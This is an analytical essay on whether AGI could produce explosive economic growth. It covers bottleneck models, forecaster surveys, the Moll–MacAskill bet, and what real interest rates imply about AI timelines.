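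AI software could also improve explosively on its own, before it affected the rest of the economy. Better AI would design better AI, and progress would accelerate if each improvement sped up research more than it made the next improvement harder to find. In the simplest version, this again means φ above zero, and the explosion comes after 1 ÷ (φ × g) years, where g is the initial rate of progress. With φ at 0.5, a technology improving at 2 percent a year would take 100 years to explode, while software improving at 100 percent a year would take two. People who work on AI may therefore expect an explosion much sooner than people who study whole economies, even if both use the same equation.

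*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and that preliminary evidence suggests progress could accelerate radically. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) examine the conditions under which this would make the whole economy grow explosively. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) describes those conditions as demanding.

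Companies can copy AI workers much faster than a human population can grow, so explosive growth could happen without new discoveries. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) add that automating many tasks in a short time would itself produce a burst of output. They examine nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and conclude that none decisively rules out growth about ten times as fast as today's. They claim only that such growth is plausible, so an economist who gives it a 10 percent chance could agree.

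### Why a few human tasks can hold back the rest

The main objection is that the condition above assumes an elasticity of one. If the elasticity is lower, human tasks become bottlenecks, and growth explodes only if machines eventually take over all of them, or very nearly all. Jones and Tonetti calculate how much output would rise if some tasks became completely free while people did the same amount of everything else:

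Output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of GDP that the newly free tasks accounted for, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which must be below one. If tasks that made up half of GDP become free and the elasticity is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and output only doubles. The table applies the formula to other cases.

| What becomes free | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 | Elasticity 1 or more |
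|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times | No limit |
| Office work (a third of GDP) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times | No limit |
| Half of GDP | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times | No limit |
| 95% of GDP | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times | No limit |

With an elasticity above one, production doesn't require people. In the earlier example of building surveys, 100 times as much desk analysis did not quite double the firm's output when the elasticity was one half. With an elasticity of two, the firm would produce about 30 times as much, because it could largely replace site visits with analysis, and more analysis would keep raising output.

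The formula probably understates the gain because it assumes that workers who lose their jobs do nothing useful afterwards. If wages were the only cost and all the displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks, making half the economy free would quadruple output at an elasticity of 0.5. The gain would still be limited, but growth would not be moderate if it arrived quickly. Spread over 20 years, a quadrupling adds about 7 percentage points to annual growth, while a doubling adds 3.5. A forecast of moderate growth therefore needs an assumption about how long the gain takes to arrive, as well as the limit that bottlenecks place on its size.

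Economists have several reasons to think the elasticity is below one. Jones and Tonetti cite 2025 estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour, and they use 0.3 for the elasticity between tasks. Aghion and colleagues point out that with an elasticity above one, accumulating machines would make growth explode even without further automation. Rich countries have accumulated machines for two centuries without explosive growth.

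Aghion and colleagues calculate that the fastest computers became about 10¹¹ times as fast between 1943 and 2016, yet economic growth did not accelerate. They explain this with Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of spending to shift toward whatever is hardest to produce more efficiently. For example, as farming became extremely productive, food became cheap and agriculture shrank to a tiny part of the economy, so further progress in farming now adds little to growth.

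### Robots and other ways around a bottleneck

One objection is that AGI would remove the bottlenecks. If AI could do the work of a million robotics engineers, robots might soon do the site visits too. In one version of Aghion and colleagues' model, superintelligent software speeds up progress in physical work, and output explodes soon afterwards. They also consider a version in which physical productivity has a fixed maximum. For example, the laws of thermodynamics limit how efficient a power plant can be, however intelligent the AI designing it.

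Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* finds the robotics argument vague. The argument assumes that robotics is held back more by a lack of intelligence than by a lack of real-world experience. Gaining that experience is slow because a robot has to attempt a task many times, and each attempt takes time. Factories must then build the robots. These are good reasons to expect a delay, but they don't show that physical work will always be a bottleneck.

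People might still do some tasks even with capable robots. Jones and Tonetti suggest as examples comforting a confused patient with dementia at night, running a kindergarten and playing professional sport. Robots may never do these jobs to people's satisfaction, since customers are partly paying for a human being. If 5 percent of tasks always required people, output would rise greatly, but growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people got better at those tasks.

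Restrepo's 2025 work on labour after AGI shows that such tasks limit growth only if they are essential. Agrawal and colleagues explain that Restrepo divides work into essential work and accessory work, which the economy can grow without. In his account, wages converge over time to the cost of the computing power needed to replace a person, and labour's share of income approaches zero even if people keep some jobs. Human violinists would not hold back growth any more than hand-knitted sweaters do today, because the economy can do without either.

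Part of the argument therefore depends on how AGI is defined. If AGI can do all essential work, including physical work, the weak-link objection no longer applies once companies have built enough machines. If AGI only has to do office work, as in the definition used by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, bottlenecks can persist long after it arrives.

Aghion and colleagues also describe two ways in which research could hold growth back. Good ideas may run out, even if machines do all the research. Better researchers would find the remaining ideas sooner but could not add to their number. And if some step of research still needs people, they may lose their incentive to invest in it, because AI would help produce a better replacement for each invention almost immediately.

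### How slowly weak links could give way

Jones and Tonetti use the past to estimate how long bottlenecks, which they call "weak links", might last. In their account, automation raises growth mainly by moving work from people to machines, which improve faster at a given task. If American firms had automated nothing new after 1950, 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity through 2023 would not have happened.

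They then project growth under two assumptions about how fast machines improve.

| | As in American business since 1950 | As in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' improvement compared with people's | 3.6 points a year faster | 9.5 points a year faster |
| Growth in 2020, when the projection starts | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | 6.1% in 2030 and 9.6% in 2040 |
| Income per person in 2060 | 13% above the old trend | Infinite, unless some essential tasks stay human |

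Income in the first projection is almost the same for 75 years whether or not machines eventually take over every task. Full automation makes a visible difference only when few human tasks are left. The second projection ends in an explosion of growth, but the weak links delay it for about 40 years. It also starts with growth of 4.2 percent, well above the 2.4 percent the United States achieved in 2021–2025, so the economy has not followed this path so far.

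The first projection is sensitive to its assumption that machines take over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. By Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula, growth would eventually explode if that rate rose to 1.75 percent. Even at the assumed rate, growth eventually reaches 19 percent a year, though only after centuries. Weak links in this model mainly delay very fast growth rather than prevent it.

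The historical estimates are uncertain too. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, machines' advantage in private business would be at least 0.1 points a year instead of at least 3.6.

Critics mainly object to using the past as a guide at all. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, complains that nothing in the model is specific to AI and that an economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago. Earlier machines replaced people in particular tasks, and the displaced workers moved to new ones. No past technology could also learn those new tasks, so evidence from tractors and spreadsheets may be a poor guide to AGI.

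Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts much of Charles Jones's reasoning but expects automation to come earlier. In the fastest of Jones's scenarios that the post discusses, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040, while the blogger expects at least 30 percent. Jones's model also produces explosive growth if automation is fast enough, so the two disagree mainly about timing. Jones and Tonetti's results are best read as a forecast for AI that spreads through the economy as past machines did, or as computers would if every industry resembled the computer industry.

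### Moll and Imas's five assumptions

Moll and Imas make the broadest recent case for moderate growth. Moll and Imas agree that double-digit growth is theoretically possible and show that a textbook model can produce it. They argue that such growth in the next 10 to 15 years would require five things to happen together:

1. Machines take over work quickly and throughout the economy.
2. People continue to spend heavily on the things machines produce.
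3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks and similar incidents do not destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology advances explosively.

The second assumption can fail even if AI works very well. Suppose automated goods make up half of GDP and their output grows by 30 percent a year, adding 15 percentage points to growth. If these goods then become so cheap that they make up only a tenth of GDP, the same 30 percent adds only 3 points. Meanwhile, people may spend more on things machines cannot make plentiful, such as personal care, live performance or housing in a desirable city.

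The third assumption is about both consumers and investors. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* discusses the writer Martin Ford's argument that an economy of mass production must decline after widespread automation, because the workers who lose their wages are also its customers. But the lost wages would become income for the owners of the machines, and demand would fall short only if those owners spent and invested too little of it.

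The need for investment is a serious obstacle to very fast growth. With Korinek and Suh's values, a fully automated economy produces 50 cents a year from each dollar of machines and loses 10 percent of its machines to wear each year. Growth is then 0.50 × the investment rate − 0.10, so 18 percent growth requires investing 56 percent of output. At a more familiar investment rate of 20 percent, the economy would not grow at all, even with AGI, unless technology improved. Very high returns might persuade people to invest much more, but at these values even 10 percent growth requires an investment rate of 40 percent.

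Better technology could make up for lower investment. If each dollar of machines produced a dollar of output a year, an investment rate of 20 percent would be enough for 10 percent growth. Moll and Imas therefore go too far when they say that all five assumptions must hold. In Korinek and Suh's model, growth reaches 18 percent without technical progress, so the fifth assumption is unnecessary if people invest enough. The five assumptions are better read as places where growth could fall short, and strength in some can make up for weakness in others.

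Moll and Imas suggest 4 to 5 percent growth as a rough alternative baseline and stress that it is not a forecast. They suspect AI insiders expect faster growth because they see extraordinary progress around them and assume the rest of the economy will follow. That may be true, but economists could make the opposite mistake by assuming AGI will spread at the pace of the technologies they have studied.

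### The bet on 15 percent growth

Moll staked $40,000 on his view against $10,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, according to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the terms agreed in August. Andrew Ho took the same side and staked $200,000 against a total of $50,000 from Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. Moll and Imas write that "we" have put money on the question, but Imas is not one of the parties.

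MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter through the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above its highest level in any quarter a year or more earlier. A rebound from a recession therefore does not count. The population includes only humans, even if official statistics someday include AI systems.

The four-to-one odds imply a 20 percent chance of such growth. The bet suggests that Moll thinks the chance is lower and MacAskill thinks it is higher, though MacAskill could still consider it unlikely. The bet also requires faster growth than the double-digit rate in dispute. If the economy grew by 12 percent a year from 2029, Moll would win the bet even though his article with Imas would have been badly wrong.

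Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sides with Moll. The bet has apparently grown since August. In November, EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reported that Moll would owe $80,000 if he lost. It named the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as supporting MacAskill's side and Robin Hanson as supporting Moll's.

### Whether AGI could speed up its own adoption

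Moll and Imas's first assumption, fast automation throughout the economy, requires firms to change how they work. In a conference paper that Agrawal and colleagues summarise, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb explain why firms might make little use of AI even if it amounted to "genius on demand". Most companies organise work so that employees rarely need to solve a truly new problem, and a genius would have little to do until managers redesigned that work.

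AGI might help with the redesign by studying a company's records, rewriting its software and training its staff. That might shorten the kind of reorganisation that took factories decades when they adopted electricity. If established firms still refused to change, new ones could replace them. Chatterji, Rock and Talamás argue in another paper from the conference that large companies lose part of their advantage when any start-up can buy expert-level intelligence.

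But AGI can speed up only some of the steps in adopting a technology. Suppose adoption would normally take 30 years, half spent on planning and reorganisation and half on construction, regulation and winning customers' trust. If AGI did the first half ten times as fast, adoption would still take 16.5 years. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* lists institutional friction as one of three testable disagreements behind the range of growth forecasts, along with whether AI's uneven abilities are temporary and whether AI can automate innovation.

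Imas has since suggested another reason for the delay in *The Economics of Intelligence* (2026), written with Koh and Legg. They argue that AI will transform the economy when AI agents become good at coordinating with each other, not just when each one becomes more competent at tasks such as coding or mathematics. An agent that writes excellent code may add little to a company if people still have to divide the work, pass on information and resolve conflicts.

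Coordination also limits how large a firm can grow. The economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because using the market for every transaction is costly, but managing people inside a firm also becomes costly as it grows. Imas writes that AI agents that coordinated well enough could let firms grow past this limit and produce an economy drastically different from today's. The transition could come suddenly, because a gradual improvement in coordination might have little effect until it passed a threshold.

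This theory would explain why the economy has changed so little while AI's test scores have risen so much. It gives less support to forecasts of moderate growth than Imas's article with Moll does, because nobody knows how far away the threshold is. Most tests of AI do not measure coordination. Imas and Legg work for Google DeepMind, which is trying to build AGI, though the theory partly explains why the company's products have not yet transformed the economy.

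### Signs that an explosion is coming

Economists can also look for early evidence instead of relying only on models. In 2015 William Nordhaus of Yale, who later won the Nobel Prize, proposed several tests of whether the economy was approaching a "singularity", meaning a sharp and continuing acceleration of growth. If machines were becoming good substitutes for everything else, productivity growth should accelerate and the owners of capital should receive a rising share of income. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

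More recent evidence is mixed. Jones and Tonetti report that capital's share of income in American private business rose from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023. Nordhaus's theory predicts such a rise, but weaker competition could also have caused it by raising profits. At that pace, the share would reach 100 percent in about another 150 years. Meanwhile, growth has stayed close to its usual rate.

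A steady capital share would not rule out explosive growth, however. In Jones and Tonetti's model, when machines improve as fast as computers and the last human tasks disappear only gradually, growth explodes while capital's share stays near 37 percent. Automating more tasks raises capital's share, but the goods machines make become cheaper, which lowers it, and the two effects cancel out. Aghion and colleagues found a similar case in which growth kept accelerating while the shares of capital and labour stayed constant.

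Employment could also be a late signal. Imas expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment or the size and number of firms. If that is right, stable employment in 2026 is weak evidence that AI will have only moderate effects, and changes in pay for work that AI can do should be more informative.

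## Whether the disagreement is about AGI's arrival or its effects

People whose growth forecasts differ widely may disagree about when AGI will arrive, how it will affect the economy, or both. Cunningham concluded in 2025 that economists and AI insiders disagree mainly about AI itself. Karger and colleagues concluded the opposite from their survey, in which economists disagreed far more about the effects of capable AI than about its likelihood. The survey is fairly strong evidence about the people who took part, but much weaker evidence about the disagreement between economists and AI company leaders.

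### The case that the disagreement is about AI

Cunningham collected forecasts of how much AI would add to annual growth between 2025 and 2035. Most economists expected 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points, while most AI insiders expected 3 to 30. If the economy would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year, after ten years it would be 23 to 41 percent larger under the economists' forecasts, and between 63 percent larger and 16 times as large under the insiders'.

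Karger and colleagues quote Cunningham's conclusion about this gap: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He decided that the main reason for it was not an economic disagreement over how much AI already affects output, how fast firms will adopt it, or how easily its services can replace people's.

Two estimates that Korinek helped produce support this view, because they differ mainly in the AI they assume. In 2023 he, Martin Baily and Erik Brynjolfsson assumed that AI would make office workers 30 percent more productive. Office work makes up about 60 percent of the economy, so output would rise by 18 percent over ten years, or about 1.8 points a year. Faster innovation would add another point a year, for a total of about 2.8. A year later, Korinek and Suh assumed that machines would take over all work within 20 years, and estimated that annual growth would reach 18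 percent.

But Cunningham's collection cannot show what the cautious economists would forecast if AGI arrived, because most of their estimates leave it out. Some of the high figures are also not personal forecasts. For example, Ege Erdil, the lead author of GATE, did not expect 30 percent growth in the United States over the next ten years.

Cunningham (2026), in *Taking AGI Literally*, argued more directly that AGI and ordinary growth are hard to reconcile. He defines AGI as AI that can do every task any person can, including physical tasks through a robot, and treats it as extra labour:

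1. By 2030 the world may have computing power equal to 100 million H100s, a widely used AI chip. Each chip runs one AI worker, and all of them work in the United States, which has about 167 million human workers and jobseekers.
2. The number of AI workers doubles every year. The combined workforce grows by 37 percent in the first year and comes close to doubling each year after that.
3. In a standard model where workers receive two-thirds of income, doubling the workforce multiplies output by 2^(2/3), an increase of 59 percent, even without new machines. Cunningham puts the increase at a third, apparently a slip that understates his case.
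4. The extra output pays for more machines, so output is soon doubling roughly every year, until land, energy or minerals run short.

Treating one chip as one worker is a guess, but the argument depends only on a fast-growing supply of AI labour. Cunningham also considers slow adoption. If the economy closed only 3.5 percent of the gap between actual and potential output each year, closing half of a fixed gap would take 20 years. Even at that rate, actual output would almost triple in five years if potential output doubled every year.

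Slower growth in potential output makes the result less extreme. If AGI arrived at the end of 2030 and potential output then grew by 18 percent a year, as in Korinek and Suh's model, the same slow adoption would hold actual growth to about 4 percent in 2035, but growth would be about 15 percent by the late 2040s. Slow adoption alone can therefore explain a few years of moderate growth after AGI, but not two decades of it.

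Bottlenecks don't refute Cunningham's argument, because by his definition AGI has not arrived while any essential task still needs a person. An economist who expects bottlenecks to last until 2080 could accept the whole argument and say that AGI will come after 2080.

### What people expect if AI advances rapidly

Karger and colleagues avoided this dispute over definitions by asking for economic forecasts under each of their scenarios. The table gives median forecasts, with the median 10th and 90th percentiles in brackets. "AI experts" are the AI company staff and policy researchers in the survey.

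| | Economists, overall | Economists, if progress is rapid | AI experts, overall | AI experts, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% (0.4–5.0) | 3.5% (1.0–7.0) | 3.0% (1.2–5.3) | 5.3% (2.3–9.3) |
| Adults working or looking for work, 2050 | 58.3% (50.0–65.0) | 55.0% (45.5–61.0) | 59.7% (53.7–65.0) | 54.0% (45.7–61.3) |

In January 2025, 62.6 percent of American adults were working or looking for work. Economists expected this share to fall to 59.2 percent by 2050 even if AI progress was slow, mostly because the population is ageing. Rapid progress would remove about another 4 percent of adults from the labour force, or roughly 10 million people.

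Economists' other answers suggest that they expected firms to use AI. In the rapid-progress scenario, their median forecast was that generative AI would assist with 62 percent of work hours in 2050. Yet they expected white-collar jobs to make up 20 percent of the labour force, about the same as in 2025, even though AI in this scenario outperforms every bookkeeper and paralegal. Either they thought employers would keep people whom AI could outperform, or they did not take the scenario literally.

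Economists and AI experts gave rapid progress similar odds, averaging 14.0 and 16.1 percent respectively, but they differed more about its effects. Assuming rapid progress, a quarter of the AI experts expected economic growth of at least 10 percent a year in the late 2040s, while a quarter of the economists expected at least 4.5 percent.

If economists adopted the AI experts' probability of rapid progress but kept their own growth forecasts for each scenario, their overall growth forecast would rise by about 0.02 percentage points. If they kept their own probability but adopted the experts' growth forecast for rapid progress, it would rise by about 0.25 points. This calculation is rough because it combines medians with averages, but the second effect is more than ten times the first.

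Some people have suggested to Cunningham that economists' forecasts are moderate because AGI could greatly help or greatly harm the economy. He answers that forecasters who believed this should have given a much wider range. The economists' range did widen, but their 10th percentile for growth was higher under rapid progress (1.0 percent) than overall (0.4 percent). They apparently thought rapid progress would improve even the bad outcomes.

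### Splitting the disagreement into parts

Karger and colleagues measured the two kinds of disagreement by splitting up the variance of the growth forecasts, which is the average squared distance from their mean. They did this in four steps:

1. They fitted a bell curve to each economist's 10th, 50th and 90th percentile forecasts, once for growth overall and once for growth under rapid progress.
2. They used the economist's probability of rapid progress to work out what the two curves implied about growth under slow or moderate progress. Some answers implied a negative variance, which is impossible, so the researchers dropped them. This removed about 16 percent of economists' growth forecasts for the late 2040s.
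3. They pooled the curves, using the same weights as in their main results.
4. They divided the total variance into four parts.

If Y is growth, R is whether progress is rapid and I is an economist chosen at random, the formula is

V(Y) = E[V(Y | R, I)] + E[V(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + E[V(E[Y | R] | I)] + V(E[E[Y | R] | I])

where E means the average, V means the variance and the vertical bar means "given". The rows below follow the order of the formula.

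| Source of variance among economists | Growth, 2025–2029 | Growth, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about how likely rapid progress is | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance in the forecasts comes from uncertainty rather than disagreement. Economists disagreed much more about growth within a scenario than about the odds of rapid progress. AI experts did too. In their forecasts for the late 2040s, disagreement about growth within a scenario accounted for 31.1 percent of the variance, compared with 0.4 percent for disagreement about the odds.

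The method does not guarantee this result. Karger and colleagues give an example with two imaginary forecasters. One puts the chance of rapid progress at 40 percent and expects it to bring 8 percent growth, while the other puts the chance at 10 percent and expects 6 percent growth. Both expect growth of about 2 percent otherwise. Disagreement about the odds then accounts for 11 percent of the variance, and disagreement about growth within a scenario accounts for only 3 percent.

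Among the real economists, disagreement about the odds of rapid progress explains little of the variance in growth forecasts, because they expected rapid progress to have little effect on growth. The variance due to this disagreement equals the variance of their probabilities times the square of the growth gap between scenarios. The published figures imply a gap of about 1.4 percentage points and a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points in the probabilities. Multiplying these gives 0.11 points of growth, compared with a total standard deviation of 2.17 points, and (0.11 ÷ 2.17)² is about 0.3 percent.

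The 19.4 percent overstates how much economists disagreed about powerful AI. Only 7.0 points come from growth under rapid progress. The other 12.4 come from growth under slow or moderate progress, where economists may have disagreed about ageing or trade. Combining slow and moderate progress also hides a disagreement about AI, since economists gave widely varying odds of slow progress. By a rough calculation, separating the two would move 1 or 2 percent of the variance into disagreement about AI. That is several times 0.3 percent but still well below 7.0, so the conclusion holds by a smaller margin.

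### When someone disagrees about both

The two disagreements are hard to separate for someone with extreme views on both, as a simple example shows. Suppose growth is 2.5 percent without rapid progress. The table shows expected growth under different views of how likely rapid progress is and how it would affect growth.

| Chance of rapid progress | Growth of 3.5% if it happens | Growth of 10% if it happens |
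|---|---|---|
| 14% | 2.64% | 3.55% |
| 50% | 3.00% | 6.25% |

The top left cell is close to the typical economist's view. Raising the chance of rapid progress to 50 percent adds 0.36 percentage points to expected growth, while raising growth under rapid progress to 10 percent adds 0.91 points. Making both changes adds 3.61 points, compared with 1.27 for the sum of their separate effects. The remaining 2.34 points depend on believing that rapid progress is both likely and transformative, so they cannot be attributed to either belief alone.

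AI company leaders such as Dario Amodei expect AGI to arrive soon and to raise economic growth substantially. An economist who adopted Amodei's timeline but not his view of AI's effects would barely change their growth forecast.

### How both conclusions could be right

Cunningham compared economists with AI insiders, whereas the variance calculation measures disagreement within each group in the survey. Bayesian Investor, a superforecaster who answered the survey, points out in *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026) that only 30 AI industry professionals took part, from a list of 2,209 (before duplicates were removed), and suspects that they were the ones who saw the least impact from AI. If so, the survey missed many of the people whose views Cunningham was trying to explain.

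The rapid scenario also falls short of AGI as Cunningham defines it, so the remaining human tasks could hold back growth. Respondents who departed from the written scenario usually assumed better software and slower progress in robotics. Karger and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring because it suggests that people misread the scenario in similar ways. But some forecasts therefore describe an economy where physical work still limits growth. An economist could forecast 3.5 percent growth for that economy and 15 percent for one with full AGI.

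A more serious problem is that the scenarios describe AI in 2030 but the growth forecasts extend to 2049, so respondents had to guess what AI would be able to do in between. In a similar survey, the blogger Bayesian Investor gave rapid progress a 49 percent chance and expected growth of 32 percent a year from 2030 to 2050. He expected machines to replace most human labour during the 2030s whether progress to 2030 was moderate or rapid. The variance calculation would count the gap between this forecast and others as disagreement about AI's effects, although much of the disagreement is about AI's abilities after 2030.

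A growth rate for the late 2040s could also miss an earlier boom. One economist explained that if firms adopted AI mainly between 2040 and 2045, growth would probably be much lower in the following five years. Karger and colleagues asked only about 2025 to 2029 and 2045 to 2049, so their results would not show a boom between those periods. Most economists probably did not expect such a boom, however. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked about growth over the whole period from 2030 to 2050, according to Bayesian Investor, and its economists gave a median of only 4.0 percent under rapid progress.

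Karger and colleagues also capped growth at 10 percent a year in the pooled forecasts, so that a few extreme answers would not dominate the variance. A forecast of 32 percent counted as 10 percent. The cap does not affect the medians, but it hides the largest disagreements about AI's effects. It also narrows the gap between growth forecasts for rapid and slower progress, so disagreement about the odds of rapid progress matters less. It is unclear which disagreement's share of the variance would rise without the cap.

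The survey displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have drawn everyone's forecasts toward them. That would make economists and AI experts look more alike in their views than they are, and make both groups appear to expect less from AI than they do.

Other analyses of the disagreement do not fully separate AGI's arrival from its effects. Carnegie Endowment (2026), a study of the debate about jobs, treats the pace of AI progress and barriers to adoption as one dispute and the strength of job creation as another. AI Frontiers attributes the gap between Acemoglu and Korinek to the tasks each thinks AI will be able to do, and the gap between Goldman Sachs and the OECD to how easily institutions can absorb AI. If AI Frontiers is right, whether the disagreement is about arrival or effects depends on which forecasters one compares.

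Bayesian Investor doubts that anyone can separate AI's abilities from its adoption when forecasting more than about ten years ahead. Very capable AI could start companies staffed mostly by AI, which would not have to wait for older firms to change. Disagreements about adoption may therefore be disagreements about whether AI will be capable enough to start such companies.

### A survey question that could settle it

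A better survey would ask about full AGI and measure its effects from the day it arrives. Restrepo (2025) provides a suitable definition, under which computing power can perform all economically valuable work. The survey would need to add that machines do this work, including physical work, as cheaply and reliably as people. It could then ask economists and AI company staff two questions:

- What is the probability that such AI will exist by 2035, by 2050 and by 2100?
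- If it does arrive, how many times larger will output per person be 5, 10 and 20 years later than on the day it arrived?

Counting from AGI's arrival would stop people from making different assumptions about AI's progress after 2030. Asking for the level of output would capture a boom even if it had already ended. The researchers would also need to report extreme answers without a cap and recruit enough people from the leading AI companies to represent the views Cunningham described.

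If Cunningham is right, both groups will expect similar growth after AGI but give very different probabilities of its arrival. For example, both might expect growth of 18 percent a year, which would make output about five times as large after ten years. If Karger and colleagues are right, economists will expect growth of only about 3.5 percent a year even after AGI, which would make output about 1.4 times as large after ten years, while many AI insiders will expect far more.

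The researchers could also give a random half of each group a scenario in which AI can do all office work but robots remain limited. If economists forecast moderate growth in this scenario and very fast growth with full AGI, their caution comes mainly from doubts about robots. If they forecast moderate growth in both, they doubt that even machines that could do everything would transform the economy.

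## What interest rates and share prices imply about AGI

Some economists infer AGI timelines from market prices rather than surveys. Investors lose money when they misjudge the future, so the price of a 30-year bond may reflect more careful forecasting than a survey answer about 2050. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that the most useful price is the real interest rate, the return on lending after inflation. If investors expected AI to make people much richer, or to kill them, they would have less reason to save, and borrowers would have to pay more interest. Long-term real rates are far below the level they would reach if investors were sure of either outcome. But rates reflect expected growth rather than AGI itself, and a one-in-five chance of explosive growth would barely show up in them.

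### How expected growth raises interest rates

A person with a dollar can spend it today, or lend it and spend 1 + r dollars next year. The interest has to make up for everything that makes next year's dollar less valuable. In a standard model, this requires

1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^γ ÷ (1 − δ)

which for small values is approximately

r = ρ + γg + δ

- r is the real interest rate.
- ρ is impatience, or how much people prefer spending now to spending a year from now.
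- g is the annual growth of consumption per person.
- γ is the curvature of utility, or how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar. If γ is 2, the value falls by three-quarters.
- δ is the annual risk that everyone dies.

Chow and colleagues define transformative AI as AI that raises economic growth above 30 percent a year or causes human extinction. If people discount the future by 1 percent a year and the curvature of their utility function is 1, growth of 30 percent implies a real interest rate of 31 percent. Extinction risk raises the rate in the same way as impatience, so a risk of 2 percent a year, or 45 percent over 30 years, would add 2 percentage points.

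Growth that starts later has a smaller effect on a long-term bond. Suppose consumption grows by 2 percent a year for ten years and then by 10 percent a year for twenty. Average growth is (10 × 2 + 20 × 10) ÷ 30, or 7.3 percent, so the 30-year real rate should be about 8.3 percent.

Actual rates are much lower. The yield on 30-year US inflation-linked bonds rose above 3 percent in August 2026, close to its highest since 2008, according to *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni 2026) reports a yield of 5.43 percent on ordinary 30-year bonds in mid-October. If investors still expected inflation of about 2.4 percent, as they had in August, the real yield was about 3 percent. The formula also gives 3 percent for an economy that grows by 2 percent a year and never has an AI boom.

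Rates were even lower when Chow and colleagues first made this argument in early 2023. *AGI and the EMH* concluded that investors were not expecting transformative AI within 30 years and were firmly rejecting timelines under ten years. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect available information. Otherwise, they wrote, markets were badly wrong, and people with short timelines could profit by betting that rates would rise. For example, if the yield on a 30-year inflation-linked bond that makes a single payment rose from 3 to 8.3 percent, its price would fall by 78 percent.

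### What a yield of 3 percent can rule out

The formula assumes that people know how fast the economy will grow. If they are unsure, a bond's price depends mostly on the futures in which growth is slow, because an extra dollar is worth most then. The table applies the same model to an economy that grows by 2 percent a year for ten years, then either grows faster for twenty years or continues at 2 percent.

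| Growth after the first ten years | Real rate if investors are certain of it | Real rate if they give it a 50% chance | Real rate if they give it a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| 10% | 8.3% | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| 18% | 13.7% | 5.2% | 3.7% |

A 20 percent chance of 18 percent growth would raise the 30-year rate by only about 0.7 points. The same chance of infinite growth would raise it hardly any more, because the bond would keep its full value in the other 80 percent of cases. A yield of 3 percent is therefore strong evidence that investors are not confident of explosive growth in the 2030s, but only weak evidence that they have dismissed it. If the rate would have been 2.5 percent without AI, a yield of 3 percent would be consistent with a 17 percent chance of the 10 percent growth path, but nobody knows the rate without AI to within half a point.

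The first row matters most for the economists in this debate because it assumes growth of 3.5 percent after AGI, the surveyed economists' median forecast under rapid AI progress. An investor who expected that growth and was certain of AGI by 2036 would predict a real rate of only 4 percent. Low rates are therefore compatible with early AGI if its economic effects are moderate. They are also compatible with AGI in 2050, because a 30-year bond bought in 2026 would cover only six years of faster growth. Even an investor certain of 10 percent growth from 2050 would predict a rate of 4.6 percent.

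Halperin makes a similarly limited claim in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, where he calls the argument a "simple gut check". The 30-year real rate was then 2.75 percent, which he described as the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. He thinks growth above 10 percent would certainly show up in rates, while growth of 5 percent would be hard to detect. He considers a radical acceleration possible in the long run, but says market prices do not point to one in the next five or ten years, and perhaps not in the next twenty.

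### Evidence from many countries

The argument fails if expected growth does not raise real rates. Earlier studies had found a weak or negative relationship, but most estimated expected inflation from past inflation. Chow and colleagues instead used inflation-linked bonds where they could. For a larger sample, they subtracted professional forecasts of inflation from ordinary bond yields. They compared these real rates with ten-year growth forecasts from a survey covering 89 countries.

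| Comparison | Change in the real rate for each extra point of expected growth |
|---|---|
| Level of rates, inflation-linked bonds | 0.60 to 0.65 points |
| Level of rates, ordinary bonds minus forecast inflation | 0.19 points |
| Changes in rates over periods from one survey to five years | 0.2 to 1 point, average 0.53 |

Every estimate was positive, and nearly all were statistically significant. At the average estimate of 0.53, an increase in expected growth from 2 to 7.3 percent would raise the real rate from 3 to about 5.8 percent. That is less than the 8.3 percent in the example but still far above actual yields.

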